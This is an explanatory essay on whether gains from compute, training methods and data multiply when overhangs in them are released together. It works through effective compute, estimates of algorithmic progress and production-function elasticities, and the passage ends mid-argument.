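# Whether AI gains multiply when hardware, algorithm and data overhangs are released together

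## What an overhang is and what it means to release one

In writing on artificial intelligence, an overhang is a stock of something AI needs, such as computing power, training methods or data, that could already produce more capability than it does. Part of the stock goes unused because something else is missing. There may be no program good enough to exploit the fastest computers, or no computer fast enough to run a good method. When the missing piece arrives, capability can rise much faster than before, so forecasters care about overhangs and would worry more about several at once than about one. How much more depends partly on whether the gains multiply, add up or interfere with one another when the stocks come into use together. It also depends on how likely such a coincidence is. These coincidences may only look common because people pick out the breakthroughs first and find the converging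 causes afterwards.

### A problem solved 43 million times faster

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, includes an example of how hardware and algorithm gains multiply. It came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, and concerned a standard production-planning model. Broadly, such a model determines what a manufacturer should make, and when, given limited machines and materials. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, an improvement by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

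The two factors multiply for a simple reason. The time a computation takes is the number of operations it needs, divided by the number of operations the machine performs per second. A better algorithm shrinks the first number and a faster processor raises the second. With new processors alone, the 1988 algorithm would have needed about 30 days. With new algorithms alone, the 1988 computer would have needed about 17 hours. If the gains had merely added up, to 44,000, having both would still have meant a wait of some 16 hours. (The council gives only the rounded factors, so these in-between times are arithmetic, not measurements, and they assume that a faster processor helps old and new algorithms equally.)

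Progress is harder to measure in most of AI than on the planning model, where the problem and its correct answer stay the same from year to year and only the running time can change. The council conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess is hard to quantify because so much of it is in the quality of the result.

Grötschel's example illustrates well how factors combine, but it is a poor guide to their usual size, partly because algorithms contributed an unusually large share. Measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, the hardware gain was three and the algorithmic gain about 4.6, roughly one and a half times as large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a broader survey from 2013, in which Katja Grace compared the two kinds of progress over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two families of optimisation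 and logic problems. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She thought even these estimates were optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract attention and problems with good measures are likely to improve faster.

It is also not obviously an example of an overhang, although people sometimes cite it as one. Over the fifteen years, hardware improved by an average of about 1.6-fold a year and algorithms by about twofold. Those averages are consistent with steady progress, without a sudden jump.

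### Stocks, and the moment they come into use

The same numbers produce a jump if a manufacturer keeps its 1988 computer and program until 2003, then replaces both in one afternoon. Its planning time falls from 82 years to a minute. A second firm that kept buying new computers but never changed its program would need about a month for the same planning run by 2003, and the new program would cut that to a minute. Progress in the wider world is identical in both cases, but the size of the jump depends on what each firm was using just before the switch. A claim about an overhang therefore needs a baseline, which means specifying whose capability has changed and what it is being compared with.

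The moment an overhang comes into use, and its effect shows in capability, is its release. What counts as a release differs a little with the input:

- **Hardware.** Large computers exist, but nobody has written software that gets the most out of them. The release comes when somebody does.
- **Algorithms.** Researchers know a training method that beats the standard one only at a scale nobody can afford. The release comes when machines of that size become affordable and a developer uses the method on one.
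- **Data.** For years the public web held billions of pages from which programs could learn very little. The release came as developers found ways to train models on raw text.

An overhang can be released long after the invention behind it. If a researcher publishes a method in 1990 and it first improves a working system in 2010, the release date is 2010. A coincident release is the release of two or more overhangs within a short period. Anyone who claims one has to specify the length of that period, because any set of releases would count as coincident if the period were long enough.

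When a newly invented algorithm puts idle chips to work, it releases only one overhang, the hardware, because the algorithm itself had not been sitting unused. But a single invention can also release two overhangs at once. For example, a new training method might make use of both idle chips and unused text, and the two releases would then coincide because they had the same cause.

Writers have used "algorithmic overhang" inconsistently, both for good algorithms that lack the hardware to run them and for good hardware that lacks algorithms. The sensible convention is to name an overhang after the resource that is available but underused. Plentiful chips without the right methods are then a hardware overhang, and known methods without enough chips are an algorithm overhang.

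Recent commentary also describes overhangs that appear once a capable model exists, whereas the older idea concerns the inputs used to make or run one. In *The Overhang* (2026), Mollick argues that existing models could already transform large parts of the economy, but that human systems and processes are slow to keep up. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Thompson discusses overhangs caused by the advance of models itself, and suggests that slower progress at the frontier would help by giving the leading labs time to reduce them.

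### Where the idea came from

The older idea goes back at least to a conference talk in Munich in October 2010. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with an argument that several AI researchers and commentators had made in one version or another. Within a few decades, processing power exceeding that of the human brain will be cheap. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write human-level software within another two decades. So human-level AI should arrive before 2060. ("Singularity" here means a runaway growth in machine intelligence, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

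Critics attack the second step. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk, notes that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps the bottleneck is a series of rare insights that nobody can hurry, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot replace a thousand working for ten.

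The argument then depends on whether hardware or software is the constraint. If it is hardware, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for extra copies, and further progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If it is software, hardware will have improved well past what a human-level AI needs by the time the software arrives. This is a "hardware overhang", and it lets the makers immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. The transition should therefore be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late but smooth transition, though he allowed that the argument was "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep".

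How much spare hardware is available for new software to use depends a good deal on whether that software arrives more or less all at once. If it arrives gradually, each somewhat better program will use some of the spare hardware, and little may be left idle by the time the last one arrives.

Three months after the talk, Salamon (2011) of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, made a similar point about speed. Salamon argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time the software exists to run AIs that think far faster than humans. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser developed the argument in a 2012 chapter and called the surplus hardware a "computing overhang".

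Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the idea beyond hardware. Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Overhangs matter because they make recalcitrance low. Buying more machines for a promising system might add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and custom chips one or two more. Bostrom thought there could also be a "content overhang", or data overhang. He imagined a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed, and gets through the Library of Congress within weeks. He thought an overhang of ready-made algorithmic improvements was possible but less likely. He placed the possible gains from software "on top of" those from hardware, but didn't work out how the two would combine.

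Readers soon asked why any of these stocks would still be unused. In the online reading group *Superintelligence 6*, one participant wondered how a system could learn to read that well without having already read most of the internet. Similarly, developers will already have bought any hardware that is cheap and useful. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so that the ability arrives in one step, but admitted that the overhang doesn't explain why the step would be sudden. The objection has mostly held for data. Developers trained language models on web text while those models were still far below human level, and the stock came into use over years.

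In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts makes a similar argument about running many copies of a new system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) Any successful program can spread quickly to millions of machines, but this rarely causes a jump in progress because the machines were already running something slightly worse, such as an older audio player. Copying software may amplify a jump that has some other cause, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could produce one.

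The same page measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. A 2007 jump in computer chess was a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five of these. The measure excludes things that start from zero, and deciding what the earlier trend was takes judgement. Still, it can be used to size a claimed release, and the rarity of large jumps is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting a claim of a large release.

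### How developers train a model

The early arguments were mostly about running a finished AI. Much of the later evidence is about training and has its own vocabulary.

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means giving the model examples, measuring the error in its output, adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this many times. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error, and it is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and a probability of one in two gives 0.69. Developers average the loss over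 a large body of text.

They count the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For standard language models a good approximation is

$C \approx 6ND$

where C is the total FLOP spent on training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

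A developer with a fixed budget can get a better model by buying more FLOP per dollar or by getting more performance out of each FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that FLOP per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year and performance per FLOP grows 3-fold a year.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model, the data and the compute. A common form is

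$L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of scale removes. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it sees more data. A, B and the two exponents are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. If the data runs out while chips remain plentiful, adding parameters still shrinks the second term, but the third stays fixed, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β however much hardware the developer uses. This is a simple example of a hardware overhang, because with more data the developer could reach a lower loss on the same chips.

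This formula has no separate term for better methods. Forecasters commonly account for them by multiplying the FLOP by an algorithmic factor to get "effective compute", as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In numerical terms, the first of the two questions is whether that factor stays the same when the FLOP grow a thousandfold.

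## How effective compute turns gains into a product

The physical compute in a training run is the developer's spending multiplied by the number of operations per dollar. A developer who spends 50 million dollars at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gets 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the budget doubles the total, and so does switching to chips that do twice as many operations per dollar, so a developer who does both gets four times as much. This multiplication is as certain as the arithmetic behind Grötschel's planning model.

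Current growth rates fit it well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which that research group updated in November 2026, the cost of training a frontier language model rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute itself. (The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend goes back to 2020 and the chip figure only to 2023.)

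A better method is harder to fit in, because it doesn't add any operations. Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains the usual solution with a graph. Training compute runs along the bottom, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and capability runs up the side. Training one kind of model at many sizes gives a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so that a model reaches any given capability with, say, a third of the compute. The old method would need three times the compute to match the new one, so 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method is worth 3 × 10²⁵ with the old. That second number is the effective compute, and the factor of three is the method's compute-equivalent gain. In symbols,

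$C_{\text{eff}} = S \times P \times G$

where S is spending, P is FLOP per dollar and G is the efficiency gain relative to some baseline method. If all three rise tenfold, effective compute rises a thousandfold.

Multiplying by G, unlike multiplying S by P, requires the new line to be parallel to the old one, so that the method saves the same proportion of compute for runs of every size. If it saves two thirds of the compute for a small run and nine tenths for a large one, no single G applies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important gains do depend on scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, calls the concept a simplification.

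### A product by assumption

The most influential estimate of G comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard collections of text was known, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. They then took the scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, and replaced both quantities with "effective" versions that grow over time:

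$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$

$L = E + A/N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha} + B/D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}$

Y is the model's publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of data. A model from a later year therefore behaves as if it were larger and had read more text than it really had. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is

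$C_{\text{eff}} \approx 6 N_{\text{eff}} D_{\text{eff}} = 6ND \times e^{(a+b)(Y-Y_0)}$

The first factor on the right-hand side is physical compute and the second is the gain from better methods. The formula multiplies them by definition, so fitting it to data determines how large a and b are, but not whether methods and compute multiply.

The two rates add, so if parameters and data each became twice as effective every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues found this same doubling time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7-fold growth a year, which people usually round to three, with a range from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

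A product fits the data, but some other forms fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version, a product, explained about 91 percent of the variation in models held back from the fit. Three other versions allowed for different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that changed over time, so that better methods could make the curve steeper and not just shift it. Those three typically explained between 88 and 91 percent.

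Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers together, so telling the forms apart would take unusual combinations, such as a 2014 method with a 2023 compute budget. Hardly anyone has had a reason to pay for such a training run.

Some forecasters skip the fitting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their convention in an appendix. Capability is written as C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of methods. Nobody can observe A directly, so forecasters calculate it as C divided by T. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. But defining A this way makes the equation true for any values of C and T, so the equation is not evidence that the two inputs multiply.

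Over long periods, estimates of effective compute depend heavily on the assumption. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate from 2014 to 2023 and found that better methods were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They call this extrapolation naive, since their data contain no compute saving of even 10,000-fold.

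### Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year, and beyond

Early results from image recognition were similar to Ho and colleagues' figure. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods doubled effective compute every nine months (2.5-fold a year) on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, with a wide confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares both figures with an estimate from prices. The price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming has fallen, and after removing a 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware, a gain of about threefold a year remains for methods. This price figure measures the cost of running a finished model, not of training one, so its agreement with the other two is less impressive than it looks.

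More recent estimates of training efficiency are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common capability scale, and its main estimate is sixfold a year. It also checks this more directly by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. The resulting estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper treats this method as quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives three- to 60-fold.

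Direct comparisons between models can give badly wrong rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year, which is implausible. Less obvious accidents of the same kind can distort an average of a few such pairs.

The measured pace of progress in methods also depends on the performance level chosen as the target, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that it could differ about tenfold between levels. They note that older methods can reach an easy level with modest extra compute, so the saving from newer methods looks small. Reaching a hard level with an old method might take an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all of the progress seems to come from newer methods.

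Ho's Epoch AI review covers most of these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold, though Ho adds that the answer might change depending on the day. The threefold figure is lower partly because it covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold figure also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers publish very little about how much compute those stages use, which makes progress there especially hard to measure.

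### When the best methods and the biggest budgets go together

Ho and colleagues' formula gives every model published on the same date the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good methods in 2025. Unequal methods can bias the formula's estimates, mainly because a lab decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

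The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement that extra inputs don't explain, divided by the improvement that extra inputs bring. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit includes only the amount of data, so it attributes the whole gain to data. The denominator is then too large and the estimate of progress too low. Conversely, a lab with excellent methods might stop scaling early because its model is already ahead. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of progress comes out too high.

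Whitfill ran simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The fitted model's estimate of progress was 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' fit overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the fit gives about 0.04. If taken at face value, this gap means the fit overstates the rate about ninefold, and 2.7-fold a year would shrink to about 12 percent a year. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, but in a later review Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

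A newer dataset suggests that a ninefold correction is too large, although it also confirms that methods differ enormously. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and allowed efficiency to differ between major developers. It estimates that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. With those lasting differences removed, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year, which is in line with the original estimate.

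This doesn't fully answer Whitfill. Even among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company gives its largest budgets to its most efficient designs, or to its least efficient ones, the same bias returns. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding cases where something unrelated to a lab's methods changed its compute.

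### What the leftover contains

Because G is whatever physical compute fails to explain, it includes a mixture of things. Steven Byrnes divides them into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post that begins by disclaiming any expertise in the subject. They are:

- improvements to the core learning method, which Byrnes thinks have been worth perhaps tenfold since 2018, leaving aside the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models)
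- techniques that let a model handle much longer texts
- engineering that suits a program to particular chips
- better data
- changes such as teaching a model to reason at length or use tools, which don't translate well into a saving of compute

Not all of these gains multiply at a steady rate each year. Engineering gains, for example, have a limit because a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its maximum speed.

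Engineering gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a lab's chips run at 60 percent of their rated speed. The lab buys many more, and delays in the connections between them lower the figure to 40 percent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. Their work makes the system one and a half times as fast, but only returns the chips to their earlier efficiency. The lab's growth in physical compute already includes the operations that the engineers recovered, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 for better methods would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that some improvements of this kind are included in an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about fourfold a year, though Byrnes says he feels odd lecturing Amodei on the subject.

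Byrnes also tries to split a real gain into factors. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about 43,000 dollars. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for 73 dollars, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might be sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. He chose these four numbers so that they would multiply to 600. Only the total and, more roughly, the hardware share were measured, and many other sets of factors would fit equally well.

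In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) models how efficiently energy is turned into useful computation as a similar product, with factors for the silicon, the number format, the model's design and the surrounding systems. Lu calls this product only a heuristic because the four factors interact strongly in practice.

### Where data enters

Data quantity, unlike data quality, is already part of physical compute. In C ≈ 6ND, training a model of the same size on twice as many tokens takes twice the FLOP. A forecaster who counts this as a twofold gain from compute and another twofold gain from data has therefore counted the same doubling twice.

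Data quality is part of G. If carefully chosen text teaches a model as much as three times the quantity of ordinary web pages, effective data triples while D stays the same. Ho and colleagues say their formula can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Their estimate of a threefold gain each year therefore already includes any improvement in quality, and a separate factor for quality would again count it twice. This makes it hard to treat a data overhang and an algorithm overhang as separate releases, because the usual estimates provide only one number for both.

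Data could account for a large share of the efficiency gains. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that the design changes between the two models can explain so large a gain. Ho thinks better data explains a good part of it, and that the other main explanation is gains that grow with scale, but isn't sure that either fits the numbers.

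Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is hard to fit into the product. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. On the graph this looks like a shift of thirtyfold or more, but the usual count leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher first. Distillation also doesn't help much at the frontier. As Ho notes, a lab that has only trained models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP can use it to reproduce those models with less compute, but can't use it to get a better model for 10²⁵ FLOP. A thirtyfold gain of this kind is real for someone who wants a model that takes little compute to train, but it shouldn't enter the product for someone trying to build the most capable one.

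### Three tenfold gains as three equal steps

Suppose the product is right after all, and that three overhangs, each worth a factor of ten, come into use together. Effective compute rises by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. This sounds far more dramatic than three separate tenfold gains, but the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$\log_{10}(S \times P \times G) = \log_{10} S + \log_{10} P + \log_{10} G$

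Each tenfold gain adds one to the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, regardless of the other gains. If capability rises in proportion to that logarithm, each of these gains raises capability by the same amount.

This describes recent experience reasonably well for broad measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. The score has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. At that rate, the three releases would add 15 points each, or 45 in all.

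Whether the three releases come in 2027, 2029 and 2031 or all in 2027, they add the same 45 points by the end of 2031. Releasing them together produces no extra gain, so only the timing differs. The timing can still matter a great deal, because people have to cope with 45 points at once instead of in three instalments.

### A thousandfold release in years of progress

How big is that jump on AI Impacts' measure, in years of ordinary progress? If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a release of size R is worth

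$\text{years} = \log R / \log g$

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that over the past decade the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 12-fold a year. They also multiply growth in hardware performance, investment and efficiency as 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten to be conservative. At 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years and 1,728-fold in three, so a thousandfold release equals about 2.8 years of ordinary progress arriving at once.

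In the newest figures, training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same yearly figure. At that rate, the thousandfold release equals just under 2.6 years of growth, less than earlier figures implied. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast methods improve, as the table shows. The table assumes fivefold yearly growth in physical compute throughout.

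| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | A thousandfold release is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold (Ho and colleagues' rate after Whitfill's ninefold correction) | 5.6-fold | 4.0 years |
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's 2026 interval) | 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 50-fold | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold (high end of the same interval) | 250-fold | 1.3 years |

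The faster progress is, the smaller the jump from a given release, because the same gains would have come soon anyway. AI Impacts found very few jumps larger than about ten years of progress. At 15-fold a year, a ten-year jump would take a release of nearly 600 billion-fold. Any plausible handful of tenfold overhangs would fall far short of that, even if they were all released on the same day.

The index gives a rough check. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 45 points would be a little over three years of progress, which is close to the other estimates. At the six points a year gained by models without reasoning, it would be seven and a half years.

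That slower trend doesn't fit well with 15 points per factor of ten. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in physical compute should have added about ten points a year even if methods hadn't improved. The problem Whitfill raised may explain the mismatch. The slope comes from comparing different models, and if models with more compute also tend to have better methods, the slope includes some of the gain from those methods. A thousandfold release would then add fewer than 45 points.

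### Scales on which the steps are unequal

All of this depends on measuring capability on a scale where multiplying compute by a given factor always raises the score by the same amount, and many common scales don't work that way.

The percentage score on a benchmark is one. Scores can't go above 100, so Mertens and colleagues worked instead with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They found that tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Converting that back into percentages gives the following scores for two imaginary models:

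| Starting score | After one tenfold gain | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 54% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

In both rows, the model improves by the same three equal steps in log-odds. Measured in percentages, however, each release adds more than the one before for the weaker model and less for the stronger one, so the releases can appear to strengthen one another in the first case and interfere with one another in the second.

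The answer is different when gains are measured by loss. Loss tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed proportion of the loss that can still be removed. That proportion is about 13.5 percent with the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses as an illustration. Three releases, each equivalent to a tenfold increase, remove about 35 percent of the original removable loss, a little less than three times what one removes.

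Thresholds have a more extreme effect. A model might be unable to do a task at all until it has 500 times today's effective compute. One tenfold release would produce no visible gain, and neither would two. A third would bring the total to 1,000 times, and the model could do the task. If the releases came years apart, the last would look like the breakthrough. Released together, the three gains would achieve something that none could alone, but a thousandfold rise in a single input would achieve the same thing.

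People often care most about economic value, but how it scales with effective compute is unknown. Genewein and colleagues say that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. If value were proportional to effective compute, one tenfold release would raise it from 1 to 10, a gain of 9. Three such gains counted separately would total 27, whereas all three releases together would raise value from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999. Releasing all three at once would therefore look dramatic, but the order and spacing of the releases would again not affect the final value.

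Redwood Research gives an example in which each increase in effective compute multiplies the number and speed of AI workers but adds a fixed amount to their ability. It guesses that once AI systems match the best human professionals, each further tenfold increase could give a developer three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and better by about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a human profession. After three such increases, the developer would have 27 times as many copies, each nearly twice as fast and about 3.6 standard deviations better.

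The value of the extra ability would depend on the job. The best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, so large gains there might be very valuable, while in other fields the returns could flatten quickly. The post acknowledges that this is speculative. There is also little evidence yet on actual value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, while benchmark scores rose quickly.

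Whether the gains multiply or add depends on the scale used to measure them. The same three releases multiply effective compute but add equal steps to a capability index. On a percentage score, their combined gain can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

One version of the question doesn't depend on how anyone measures capability, though. On Ho's graph, a compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between two lines, which is the compute saved at a given level of performance. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis moves both lines together and doesn't change that distance. If two changes to a model each cut the compute needed threefold, researchers can test whether together they cut it ninefold by training models with each change alone and then with both.

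## When inputs need one another: complements and substitutes

Economists would describe the result of such an experiment with a production function, a formula for the most output a producer can get from each combination of inputs. A clothes maker's inputs might be cloth, sewing machines and workers. An AI developer's might be computing power, training methods and data, with some measure of capability as the output.

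Different combinations can give the same output. A developer who is short of data might make up for it with a larger model, for example. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another in this way:

$\sigma = \frac{d \ln (x_2/x_1)}{d \ln (MP_1/MP_2)}$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two inputs, and MP₁ and MP₂ are their marginal products, the extra output from a little more of each. The formula divides the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs by the percentage change in the rate at which one can replace the other, holding output constant.

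The elasticity is easier to understand from how buyers respond to price changes. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing, and a lab wants to do the same work as cheaply as possible. If σ is 1, the lab will use twice as much computing per employee. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and if σ is one half, only about 1.4 times as much. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Electricity from two power stations is one extreme, where σ is infinite, and left and right shoes are the other, where it is zero.

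### Three tenfold releases under four production functions

Suppose hardware, methods and data each start at 1, and each has an overhang that will raise it to 10 on release. A common production function with the same elasticity everywhere, and equal weights on the inputs, is

$Y = \left( \frac{x_1^{\rho} + x_2^{\rho} + x_3^{\rho}}{3} \right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$

With perfect substitutes, output is the average of the three inputs, so one release raises it to (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4. As σ approaches 1, output becomes the cube root of the inputs' product, a Cobb–Douglas function, and one release raises it to the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. With σ at one half, output is 3 divided by the sum of the inputs' reciprocals, so one release raises it to 3/(0.1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.43. As σ approaches zero, output becomes the smallest of the three inputs, so one release has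 no effect.

| Production function | σ | One release | Two releases | Three releases | Product of the three separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 4 | 7 | 10 | 64 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 10 | 10 |
| Elasticity one half | 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Minimum of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

All four functions reach 10 after the third release, because each gives ten times the output when every input is ten times larger. Complementarity shifts more of the improvement to the last release without making the final result larger. That release multiplies output by 1.4 with perfect substitutes and by 10 with the minimum function.

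The last column gives a test for whether gains multiply. The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains with substitutes (sub-multiplicative), equal to it with Cobb–Douglas, and larger with complements (super-multiplicative). The formula for effective compute, S × P × G, is also a Cobb–Douglas function, but its exponents are 1 instead of one third. Three tenfold gains therefore raise effective compute a thousandfold, but produce only a tenfold gain in the table. Cubing every number in the table removes this difference. With σ at one half, tenfold gains in one, two and three inputs would then give 2.9, 15.6 and 1,000, and the combined gain would still exceed the product of the separate ones.

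Complementarity also limits how much a single input can raise output. With σ at one half, unlimited hardware would raise output only to 1.5 if methods and data stayed at 1. A tenfold increase in hardware already raises it to 1.43, so any further hardware would add very little until methods or data improved. This ceiling disappears when σ is 1 or more.

### Do overhangs need complements?

According to a 2022 argument, overhangs exist only where inputs are complements. If hardware and algorithms are perfect substitutes, a developer with plenty of hardware gets its full benefit immediately, and better algorithms later add as much as they would have without it. If they are perfect complements, the scarcer input limits output, so most of the hardware sits unused until the algorithms catch up. Making one input cheaper or more productive therefore creates an overhang when σ, the elasticity of substitution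 between the inputs, is below 1. This matters to anyone who hopes to steer AI development towards one input and away from another.

The argument is mostly right but needs care about which input has the overhang. It places the overhang in the input that nobody improved. Suppose output equals the smaller of hardware and algorithms, both start at 1, and hardware doubles. Half the hardware is now idle, which is usually called a hardware overhang.

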